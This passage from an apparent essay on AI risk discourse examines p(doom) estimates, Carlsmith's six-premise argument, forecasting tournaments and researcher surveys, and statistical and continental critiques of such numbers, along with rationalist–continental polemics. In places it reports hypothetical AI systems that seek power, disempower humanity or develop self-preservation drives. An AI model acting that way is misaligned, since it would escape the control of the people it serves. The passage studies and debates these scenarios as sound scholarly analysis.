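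Razeghi supports this with a study by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, who sorted such comparisons by whether the principles agreed on the better answer, conflicted, or favoured neither. The last two groups made up a large share of the cases. Annotators sometimes disagreed even where the principles agreed. The label records only which answer won. A company can therefore advertise its principles while the annotators' unrecorded choices decide how the model behaves. Buyl and colleagues call this "alignment-washing".

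Razeghi draws a conclusion about testing. Whether a model answers, refuses or asks what the user meant becomes visible only when it writes its own replies, but many tests score a fixed set of stored answers. Let P be the distribution of requests together with the model's own answers, and Q the distribution of the same requests with the stored answers. A loss function scores how bad each answer is, from 0 to a maximum L. Then:

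|average loss under P − average loss under Q| ≤ 2 × L × TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose that there are only three types of answer:

| | Stored answers | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 98% | 60% |
| Request for clarification | 0% | 30% |
| Harmful answer | 2% | 10% |

If a harmful answer has a loss of 1 and the others 0, the test on stored answers gives a risk of 2%, while users face a risk of 10%, so the test is wrong by 8 percentage points. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences, (38% + 30% + 8%) ÷ 2 = 38%. The formula therefore guarantees only that the test is wrong by at most 76 percentage points.

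An engineer could do little with this guarantee. The two averages can never differ by more than L anyway, so the formula adds nothing once the distance reaches one half, and distributions over long texts will usually be much further apart. Estimating the distance also requires samples of the model's own answers, and anyone who has those can score them directly.

The advice behind the formula is sound, though. Engineers can test models on the models' own answers, and many already do. They can also record why an annotator put one principle above another, as judges give reasons for their decisions. The testing does not require Gadamer, and Razeghi says that the formula does not model interpretation. The case for recording reasons owes more to hermeneutics, but analytic philosophers could have found a basis for it in Wittgenstein, who also argued that a rule does not fix its own application.

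Razeghi's paper bears on one of the survival stories. Cappelen and colleagues count making sure that a system's goals carry over to new situations as an unsolved problem of alignment. If Razeghi is right, better-written principles will not be enough to solve it. Razeghi does not discuss whether the resulting mistakes could be catastrophic.

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, worries that people who use language models to interpret texts, for example in law and education, will mistake fluent output for a text's settled meaning. This could happen when a summary of a court case omits the dissenting opinion. Razeghi reserves the word "understanding" for humans and treats the output as a candidate reading, for which a person must take responsibility. A system could state its sources and the jurisdiction at the start, show rival readings side by side, and link its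 claims to the passages that support them.

Razeghi also proposes six criteria for judging the result:

- It fits the parts of a text to the whole.
- It notices ambiguity.
- It presents more than one defensible reading.
- It gives traceable evidence.
- It admits its limits.
- It helps users to deliberate for themselves.

Engineers could build most of this with existing tools, and tests already exist for some of the criteria, such as faithfulness to a source. The paper reports no new experiments, so it doesn't show whether readers would make fewer mistakes.

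By Razeghi's own description, hermeneutics began as a technique for interpreting texts, and Heidegger and Gadamer turned it into an account of how understanding is possible at all. Turning it into a checklist makes it a technique again and loses some of the philosophy. Razeghi also acknowledges being trained in computer science, not philosophy. The two papers show that hermeneutic ideas can enter the engineering literature as an inequality and a list of criteria, but they are weak evidence that the two communities have begun to read each other, because the same engineer wrote both.

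## Surveys of extinction risk and the case against the numbers

Writers on AI risk often attach probabilities to their premises. Many also publish a single p(doom), and in 2026 these figures varied widely even among people who build AI systems. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list several. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor agree to slow it down.

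Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20%. But according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he also told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is "just making a wild guess". Analytic and continental critics agree with that remark for different reasons.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) explains the reasoning behind its estimate more fully than most. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the main funder of Bostrom's institute. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

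| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
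| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Someone who is now certain of the first two premises and keeps Carlsmith's other four probabilities gets about 10% from the same multiplication.

Small changes to the probabilities of the premises greatly affect the result. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 2%, though hardly anyone could justify choosing 50% over 40% for the third premise. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high guesses, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

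Multiplying many steps can also push an estimate too low. The pseudonymous blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that in 2015 Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won, probably because whatever carried him through one stage also helped him through the next. Carlsmith knew of this danger, but pointed out that an argument with only one or two premises hides how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5%, but he thought this proved little because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six.

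Because the steps are visible, opponents can attack them one at a time, which they cannot do with Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not support a claim strong enough for arguments like this one. A reader who agrees might halve the probability of the fourth premise, which would halve the overall probability.

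### Two attempts at persuasion

Forecasters have tried to improve such guesses by making people defend them. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The others were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events up to two years ahead. Participants wrote their reasons, argued with one another and could earn money for being persuasive.

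The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The institute concluded that "few minds were changed".

The experts were an unusual sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out. One participant recalled in a comment on the announcement that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning.

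The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt that avoided some of these problems. For eight weeks in spring 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics read, wrote and held video calls. The median estimated chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

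Different expectations about the near future do not explain much of the disagreement either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best, whether testers would find dangerous abilities in AI systems, would close the gap by only about 5%. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans in nearly all economically important areas by 2100, but the worried group expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

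The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the disagreement to different general views about the world and about which kinds of argument to trust. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for predicting the future.

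Here the two sides disagreed about what counts as a good argument, even though they all stated their beliefs as probabilities. The analytic–continental split is therefore not the only source of such disagreements. The two sides still understood each other, which suggests that a difference in style need not lead to a failure of understanding like the one between Searle and Derrida.

### Asking AI researchers

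The most cited figures come from a larger and less demanding survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). In October 2023 it received responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. It used three wordings of the extinction question, and no respondent saw more than one.

| Chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median | Mean |
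|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| From future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| From human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the first wording ranged from 0% to 70%.

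Loss of control is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than destruction by AI in general. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave higher numbers. No individual was inconsistent, but the group's answers break the first norm of Bayesian reasoning, that credences must obey the laws of probability. Grace and colleagues accept that such wording effects make even averaged answers unreliable, but they think educated guesses are better than none.

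The results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before the event began. People who attend a public event on AI and extinction are more likely to be worried already.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the views behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

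Even so, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the least worried people knew least about such ideas. Field infers that AI safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. The correlation may partly arise because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

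Field found that most of the AI specialists surveyed barely knew one of the central ideas of AI risk thought, which makes it less surprising that readers of Heidegger did not know it either.

Newer surveys ask more exact questions. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel for the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 2% if progress is slow and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about a smaller disaster, giving a 70% chance, compared with the experts' 62%, that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050.

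*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has more alarming results. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and judged that 18 of them had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But "catastrophic" here could mean a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, about $160 billion in the 2021 prices that Carlsmith quotes. A headline about experts and catastrophe can therefore refer to damage on the scale of a major hurricane or to human extinction.

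### No reference class and no track record

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most developed statistical objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for extinction by AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Car insurers set a driver's premium by looking at the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. None of these is evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

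Another way to estimate a risk is to use a reliable theory. We can use physics to predict an asteroid's damage from its size, and thousands of small impacts show how rare the large ones must be. Nothing comparable exists for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

That leaves the forecaster's record. Success in predicting elections would not make anyone believe the same person's forecast of an alien landing. In addition, the usual scoring rules hardly register mistakes about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always reports the true probability and a rival who also knows it but never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the calculation goes roughly like this:

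1. The two differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, which make up 1% of the total.
2. With a common scoring rule, the better forecaster gains about 0.01 on each of these events, and so about 0.0001 on the average event.
3. Luck makes single scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts is still uncertain by about √(0.1/N).
4. That uncertainty falls clearly below 0.0001 only when N reaches about a hundred million.

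Their conclusion that nobody could detect such a bias in practice goes too far. If the second forecaster gives 1% to each of a thousand unrelated rare events, about ten should happen. If none does, the forecaster is almost certainly exaggerating. The problem of the reference class is harder to solve, because a good record of forecasting lightning strikes would still be weak evidence that someone can forecast AI risk.

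Some researchers of existential risk have made similar criticisms of their own field. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of danger. In one case, two teams estimated how likely laboratory research on influenza was to start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape, yet their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Beard and colleagues still favor numerical estimates, because people have to decide which dangers to tackle first. They recommend questioning panels of experts in structured rounds.

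However, the way a question is asked can still affect a panel's answers. titotal quotes an experiment in which college graduates, answering in percentages, gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers later showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". This time the answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. Experts have probably thought about the question more and may be harder to sway, but nobody in the tournament tested this.

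The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Experts had given AI systems an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%, but AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and overall they were about equally accurate. People with better short-term records were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest.

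The statistical objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats p(doom) as a measurement. It applies equally to confident low estimates, and it does not come from continental philosophy. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on guesses that forecasters cannot justify, but they do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

### What numbers do in public

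People can give a guess more weight than its author intended once it is stated as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how experts express vague fears as precise-looking figures, which policymakers then reduce to vague impressions. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist because her p(doom) was 15%.

Scholars studied the authority of numbers long before anyone spoke of p(doom). The American historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professions turn to calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide".

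The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had applied a similar suspicion to modern dangers in *Risk Society* (1986). Radiation and toxic chemicals are invisible, cross borders and can harm people not yet born. Private insurers refused to cover nuclear power in full, which Beck took as a sign that calculation had reached its limit. He thought experts who go on calculating also settle moral questions without admitting it. When they set an official limit on a poison, for example, they decide how much of it people have to tolerate.

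Carlsmith's sixth premise is a good example of what Beck had in mind. The premise is that it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to take permanent control from humanity. This is a judgment about what is valuable, which Habermas would have wanted the public to discuss. Carlsmith gives it 95% and adds that he has not thought about it very much. Readers of his argument can see this and substitute their own figure, which they could not do if they heard only that a researcher estimated a 5% risk.

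AI systems now repeat such figures. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the first of the three survey questions. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. Longer reasoning barely changed the answers, though more expensive models tended to give higher ones. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, since 18% of the models' explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasts. People who ask a chatbot about AI risk may wrongly conclude that there is agreement about it.

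Critics also object to the origins of the researcher surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the surveys to effective altruism and reports the objection that speculation about extinction distracts society from discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights. A survey's funding helps to explain why researchers ask so often about this danger and not about others, though it does not make the results wrong.

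### Catastrophe and gambling

Continental philosophers have a different objection. They doubt that the end of humanity belongs in a calculation at all, however good the estimate.

Günther Anders thought the problem was that people cannot grasp what the numbers stand for. In his main work, whose first volume appeared in 1956, he argued that people can now produce far more than they can imagine or feel. A person can mourn one victim and perhaps picture ten, but killing a hundred thousand is technically no harder than killing one. Anders called the result blindness to the apocalypse. He would not have expected Bostrom's calculation, in which a tiny reduction in risk is worth a hundred million lives, to move anyone.

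Anders also argued that the atomic bomb was not really a means to anything, because using it could destroy every purpose it was meant to serve. A decision theorist can reply that the purposes belong to the people choosing now, who may care about what happens after their deaths. This reply answers Anders's logical point but not his point about imagination.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear" for judging new technology. He argued that people know best what they value when they imagine losing it, so they should look for a technology's threats before its promise. He also gave bad forecasts priority over good ones. In his view, people may gamble with what is theirs, and sometimes with part of what belongs to others, but never with everything others have, including their existence, however large the possible gain.

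Jonas's rule conflicts with continuity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. If a world of great wealth is the best option, the world as it is comes second, and extinction is the worst, continuity requires some lottery between wealth and extinction to be exactly as good as the world as it is. Jonas denies that any such lottery exists, even one with a 99.999% chance of wealth. In this form, the claim that catastrophe is not a lottery outcome amounts to rejecting that one condition.

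Taken literally, however, the rule prohibits too much, because almost any action carries some remote chance of disaster. It also gives no answer when both options look dangerous. I. J. Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Someone who has to choose between Good's fear and Bostrom's must judge which is more likely, and so has to estimate probabilities after all.

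Under some assumptions, a recent economic model comes close to Jonas's position. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to avoid extinction by AI. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal even if the probability were low. If the risk could not be reduced to zero, the planner might choose not to build AI that can do all human work. The result changes if welfare can rise without limit as wealth grows, because the gains may then outweigh extinction, whereas for Jonas no amount of wealth would make a difference.

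In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy drew on Anders and Jonas for what he called enlightened doomsaying. Dupuy had trained as an engineer and written about game theory and Newcomb's problem, so he knew the formal methods he set aside. He thought that people often know a disaster is coming and still do not believe it. His example was the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before 1914 a great war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. A more exact probability would not have helped, because people did not lack information.

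Dupuy's remedy was to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and then work to prevent it. This looks contradictory, since a disaster that people prevent was never part of the future. In a parable Anders had written about the same difficulty, Noah, whose warnings everyone ignores, dresses in mourning. When the neighbours ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter and a roofer come to help with the ark, so that his words may turn out to be false. Dupuy therefore left the predicted catastrophe slightly uncertain, so that people could believe a warning and it could still turn out to be false.

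Beard and colleagues also note that an estimate of a risk can change the risk, so they assume that people go on making about the same effort to prevent it. The experts who rated 24 risks gave separate answers for a world with sensible precautions and a world without them. Specifying the level of prevention solves the logical difficulty, but not the problem Dupuy cared about most, which was how to make people act on what they already know.

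In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods describe existential risk research as a mixture of utilitarian ethics, statistics and transhumanism that overlooks how much more danger some communities and ways of life are in than others. Measured against 10¹⁶ future lives, the destruction of one people counts for almost nothing, even though it ends that people's world. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's calculation, but it does not apply to Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies probabilities and does not count lives.

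### The Bayesian replies

Defenders of the numbers answer that nobody can avoid them. Carlsmith writes that people's actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future even if they make no forecast. Suppose a government values the loss from a catastrophe at $100 trillion and could certainly prevent it by spending $1 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe exceeds $1 billion ÷ $100 trillion, or 1 in 100,000. A government that refuses to spend the money is acting as if the probability were lower, even if no official has thought about it.

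The reply works against people who think they can stay neutral, but it proves less than it seems to. It requires that the government can assign a value to the catastrophe, which Jonas would deny. It also requires that the government's choices fit a single probability. The bets on Ellsberg's urn show that reasonable people's choices may not, so a decision may reveal only a range of probabilities.

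Narayanan and Kapoor accept something like a range of risk, since they want governments to choose policies that work across many possible levels of risk and help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The question was fair, because their claim is itself a judgement of probability, even though it gives no number.

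The second reply is that other people can criticise a stated number. Beard and colleagues point out that those who give a subjective probability have to set out their reasons, which others can then challenge. Carlsmith did so, and critics have attacked his premises. This reply does not defend the surveys, because respondents give a figure without reasons. It also does not defend the remarks researchers make in interviews, and most p(doom)s in circulation come from these two sources.

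Carlsmith also prefers numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" leave people unsure whether they disagree. The 2023 debate supports him, since the gap between 20% and 0.12% would have been easy to miss if both sides had only called the risk serious. But people who give different numbers can still agree on how serious the risk is or what to do about it. One of the sceptics told the Forecasting Research Institute that a 1% risk counts as high, and another said that the right policy would be the same at 1% as at 25%.

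Jonas and Dupuy were at least as alarmed as the worried forecasters, without relying on a probability estimate. They disagree with the Bayesians about what a low estimate would permit. In an expected-utility calculation, a large benefit can usually justify accepting some small enough chance of extinction, and p(doom) matters because it might turn out to be that small. Under Jonas's rule, nobody has the right to accept even that chance on behalf of everyone else.

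## Polemics and caricature

Forecasters and their statistical critics mostly quote each other accurately. Bloggers, magazine essayists and public debaters are less careful, and their mistakes are evidence of what each side thinks the other believes.

### Rationalists on continental theory

Yudkowsky thinks much of literary theory is empty. In the LessWrong post *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, he imagines a postmodernist professor who teaches that an invented novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen, is a "post-utopian". Students can repeat this and argue about it for years without expecting anything in particular from Wilkinsen's books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" and advises people to ask what they would experience if a belief were true. Carnap's attack on Heidegger relied on a similar demand.

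The test is better than its example, the label "post-utopian". Utopian novelists portray ideal societies, so a reader can expect a post-utopian to portray one that fails. Real continental texts sometimes pass the test too. Adorno wrote in *Minima Moralia*, a book of short reflections, that marriage as a community of interests "unfailingly means the degradation of the interested parties". Any couple who share their money and treat each other well would count against this, so the claim has a meaning even though it is probably false.

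Adorno's passage came up in a quarrel that Matthew Adelstein, a young philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, started in November 2025. Adelstein calls continental philosophy a "hideous admixture of literary analysis, gibberish, and argument" and suspects that five readers who counted the premises in one of its arguments would get five different answers. Singal (2025) quotes his attack at length in *Why It Is (Maybe) Safe To Conclude Some Legendary Thinkers Are Charlatans*. Adelstein also takes AI risk seriously, and *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, by a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, credits him with getting the most important part right.

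One of Adelstein's examples comes from the American gender theorist Judith Butler, who writes that gender is also the cultural means by which people establish sex as something natural and "prior to culture". He treats this as a bad inference. The writer Nathan Witkin correctly replied that the passage contains no inference, only a series of related claims. The economist Brad DeLong, who is not an AI risk writer, then asked what reasons Butler has for the claims, since our remote ancestors had sexes before they had culture. Butler's point seems to be about how sex came to count as a purely natural fact, which the biology of our ancestors does not settle. But Butler also writes that culture "produced" sexed nature, which invites DeLong's reading. Adelstein's main complaint is about unclear writing, and a clearer sentence would have prevented this confusion.

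In *Let Us Attack "Continental Philosophy" & Philosophers!* (2025), DeLong recalls a student seminar on deconstruction that convinced him that much continental philosophy was "an intellectual power game". He says its players reject a rival's view because it is only a map, not the territory, and then present their own map as if the objection did not apply to it. He thinks only academic alliances explain whose maps escape the objection.

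Heidegger fits this description when he dismisses every warning of decline as technological behaviour and then issues one himself. Adorno fits it less well. DeLong, replying to a defender of the marriage passage, is right that it contains declarations and no "what if", but it also contains an argument. Adorno considers whether the rich might have decent marriages, since they need not marry for money. He rejects the idea because he thinks they would not defend their privileges unless pursuing their interests were second nature to them. The premise is doubtful, but a reader can follow the reasoning.

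Adelstein made careless mistakes too. RealClearBooks' *Literary Philosophy and Philosophical Literature* (2025) points out that he accuses Hegel, who wrote in German, of a "dreadful perversion of the English language". He was presumably judging a translation.

Singal, a journalist, goes further and defends dismissing Derrida and Lacan largely unread. He relies on a message the linguist Noam Chomsky posted online in about 1995, which said that friends in physics could explain their work to him at a level he understood, but that nobody who claimed to understand Derrida could do the same. This is a reasonable shortcut for someone with limited time, but the result depends on which experts one asks. In a later post, *Liking Clear Writing Isn't A Fetish, Actually!*, Adelstein cites as obscure a sentence in which Derrida calls writing a "mediation of mediation". The sentence is hard to read but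 meaningful. Derrida's point is that Western philosophers have treated speech as a sign of thought and writing as a mere sign of speech, and have therefore ranked writing lowest.

### A rationalist who checked

Muehlhauser's posts contain the harshest rationalist criticism of continental philosophers. In *Philosophy*, he compares their work to "Uncle Joe's musings on the meaning of life", dressed up in big words and long footnotes. In *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, he writes that Heidegger is "pretty darn useless for figuring out what's true", though people may enjoy reading him, as Muehlhauser enjoyed watching *Game of Thrones*.

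Three years later, while studying old predictions about AI for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser read the report that Hubert Dreyfus had written for RAND in 1965. Muehlhauser (2016) admits that he had suspected AI researchers were right to ignore Dreyfus, because he expected little from "a continental philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger". After reading the report, he judged its criticisms "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". It was written in plain language that he could follow without having read any phenomenology. He also found that AI researchers had often misrepresented Dreyfus in ways that anyone could detect by reading the report. The former AI researcher Philip Agre described a similar disdain for philosophy among his colleagues.

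This case is better evidence about the analytic–continental divide than any of the insults. The label "continental" made a curious and well-read man expect nothing of value, and clear prose changed his mind. This supports the modest claim about style, that habits of writing stop people from reading one another. Singal's shortcut would have failed here, because the experts of the 1960s said Dreyfus was wrong. *AI prediction case study 2*, on LessWrong, calls his partial vindication "a stark warning", but adds that trusting every outsider would also have been a mistake, since most outsiders' predictions fail.

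Other rationalists have treated postmodernism as a warning about themselves. *Guarding Against the Postmodernist Failure Mode* raises questions about LessWrong's insularity. It quotes an engineer who defends his profession's jargon in general but cannot defend a friend's use of "grep", a command for searching text, to mean digging through a backpack. Scott Alexander, probably the best-known rationalist blogger, tried to explain postmodernism sympathetically in *Postmodernism For Rationalists (my attempt)*. He later retracted the post because people he trusted told him the explanation was not good.

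The passages Adelstein and DeLong attack concern gender, marriage and writing. Neither disputes what Heidegger or Anders wrote about machines, so these polemics are not evidence that the AI risk community read the European criticism of technology and rejected it.

### Science fiction and Pascal's wager

Few of the loudest critics of AI risk thought are continental philosophers. In the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues call extinction by superintelligent AI "a well-known Hollywood plotline" and warn against "pseudo-religious fervor". Three of the four are professors of computer science or mathematics in Montreal, and the other is a vice president at Google.

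Their religious comparison is with Pascal's wager. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence, because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. Richards and colleagues think warnings about extinction work the same way, since an infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero.

The loss in Bostrom's calculation is finite. If the reduction in risk were 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻⁸, the result would be 10⁻⁴ lives, which would justify almost no expense. The comparison with Pascal is still partly right, because 10¹⁶ future lives will outweigh most ordinary concerns at any probability people are likely to suggest. It does not apply to researchers who think the chance of catastrophe is 5% or more, because a risk that high would be worth worrying about even if far fewer lives were at stake.

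Richards and colleagues also ask why researchers don't stop all AI research if the risk is plausible. They suspect that most would refuse to stop, and conclude that these researchers do not really believe in the danger. But more than 33,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments, and a researcher who believes in the danger might continue because rivals would not stop.

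The rest of their essay makes a serious argument. Species have died out because another species competed with them for resources, hunted them or changed their environment, and AI now does none of these things to humanity. AI systems depend on people for power, chips and repairs, and a superintelligence would recognise this and "seek to preserve humanity". Before it could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, factories and power plants, which would give governments many chances to intervene.

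They are using instrumental convergence without naming it, since the AI would protect people only as a means. The protection lasts only as long as the AI depends on people, and they concede that a fully automated economy might lead an AI to decide that people are superfluous. Their disagreement with Omohundro is therefore mostly about how long automation will take and whether people would notice the danger in time. They also point out that intelligence does not usually drive extinction, and that the spread of plants probably helped to cause a mass extinction in the Devonian period. That example can also support the other side, because the plants did this without hostility, by changing the atmosphere.

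The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dismissed AI risk as "just science fiction" in a public debate in June 2023. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, replies that someone in 1920 would have said the same of a moon landing in 1969, and someone in 2017 of what GPT-4 could do six years later. These examples show that resemblance to fiction does not refute a prediction, although most of the inventions in old science fiction never arrived. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who openly sides with AI safety, accepts that some of that side's stories put readers off. In the best known, an AI built to make paperclips destroys humanity to make more of them. For readers who cannot take this "cartoonish scenario" seriously, he recommends one in which automated companies gradually escape human control.

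### The TESCREAL genealogy

In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the origins of AI risk thought. Their acronym TESCREAL covers seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superintelligence to transform the world, cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, presents the paper as explaining how building artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in the AI industry. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind this goal to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*,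 Torres argues that AI "boosters" and "doomers" share these origins.

The social history is largely accurate, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians. Muehlhauser classified 65 published forecasts of when AI would reach roughly human level and similarly found that 18 came from "a relatively tight-knit group of futurists" who had gathered on mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded with people who had. He took this as a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the forecasts, which is a sensible use of the history of an idea.

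The genetic fallacy is calling a belief false because of where it came from. Greenberg (2022), in *The differences between analytic and continental philosophy*, discusses it with the Oxford philosopher Alexander Prescott-Couch, who is writing a book about genealogy. A belief's origin does count against it if people would have no other reason to hold it. But I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about controlling machines in the 1960s, before the Extropians existed. DeLong's explanation of Adorno has the same weakness. He turns from the text to Adorno's marriage and upbringing, which could explain why Adorno wrote the passage but doesn't show that it is wrong.

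Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the link they draw to eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as the claim that nobody can safely build a system whose applications are undefined. Engineers test a bridge or a medical device against its intended use, but a system meant to do anything has no specific use to test against. Many AI safety researchers would accept much of this argument, and Häggström himself writes that nobody has yet presented a convincing plan for alignment.

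He shows that Gebru and Torres quoted Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly. Hinton had called superintelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres left out the addition, which makes Hinton appear not to care about bias and discrimination.

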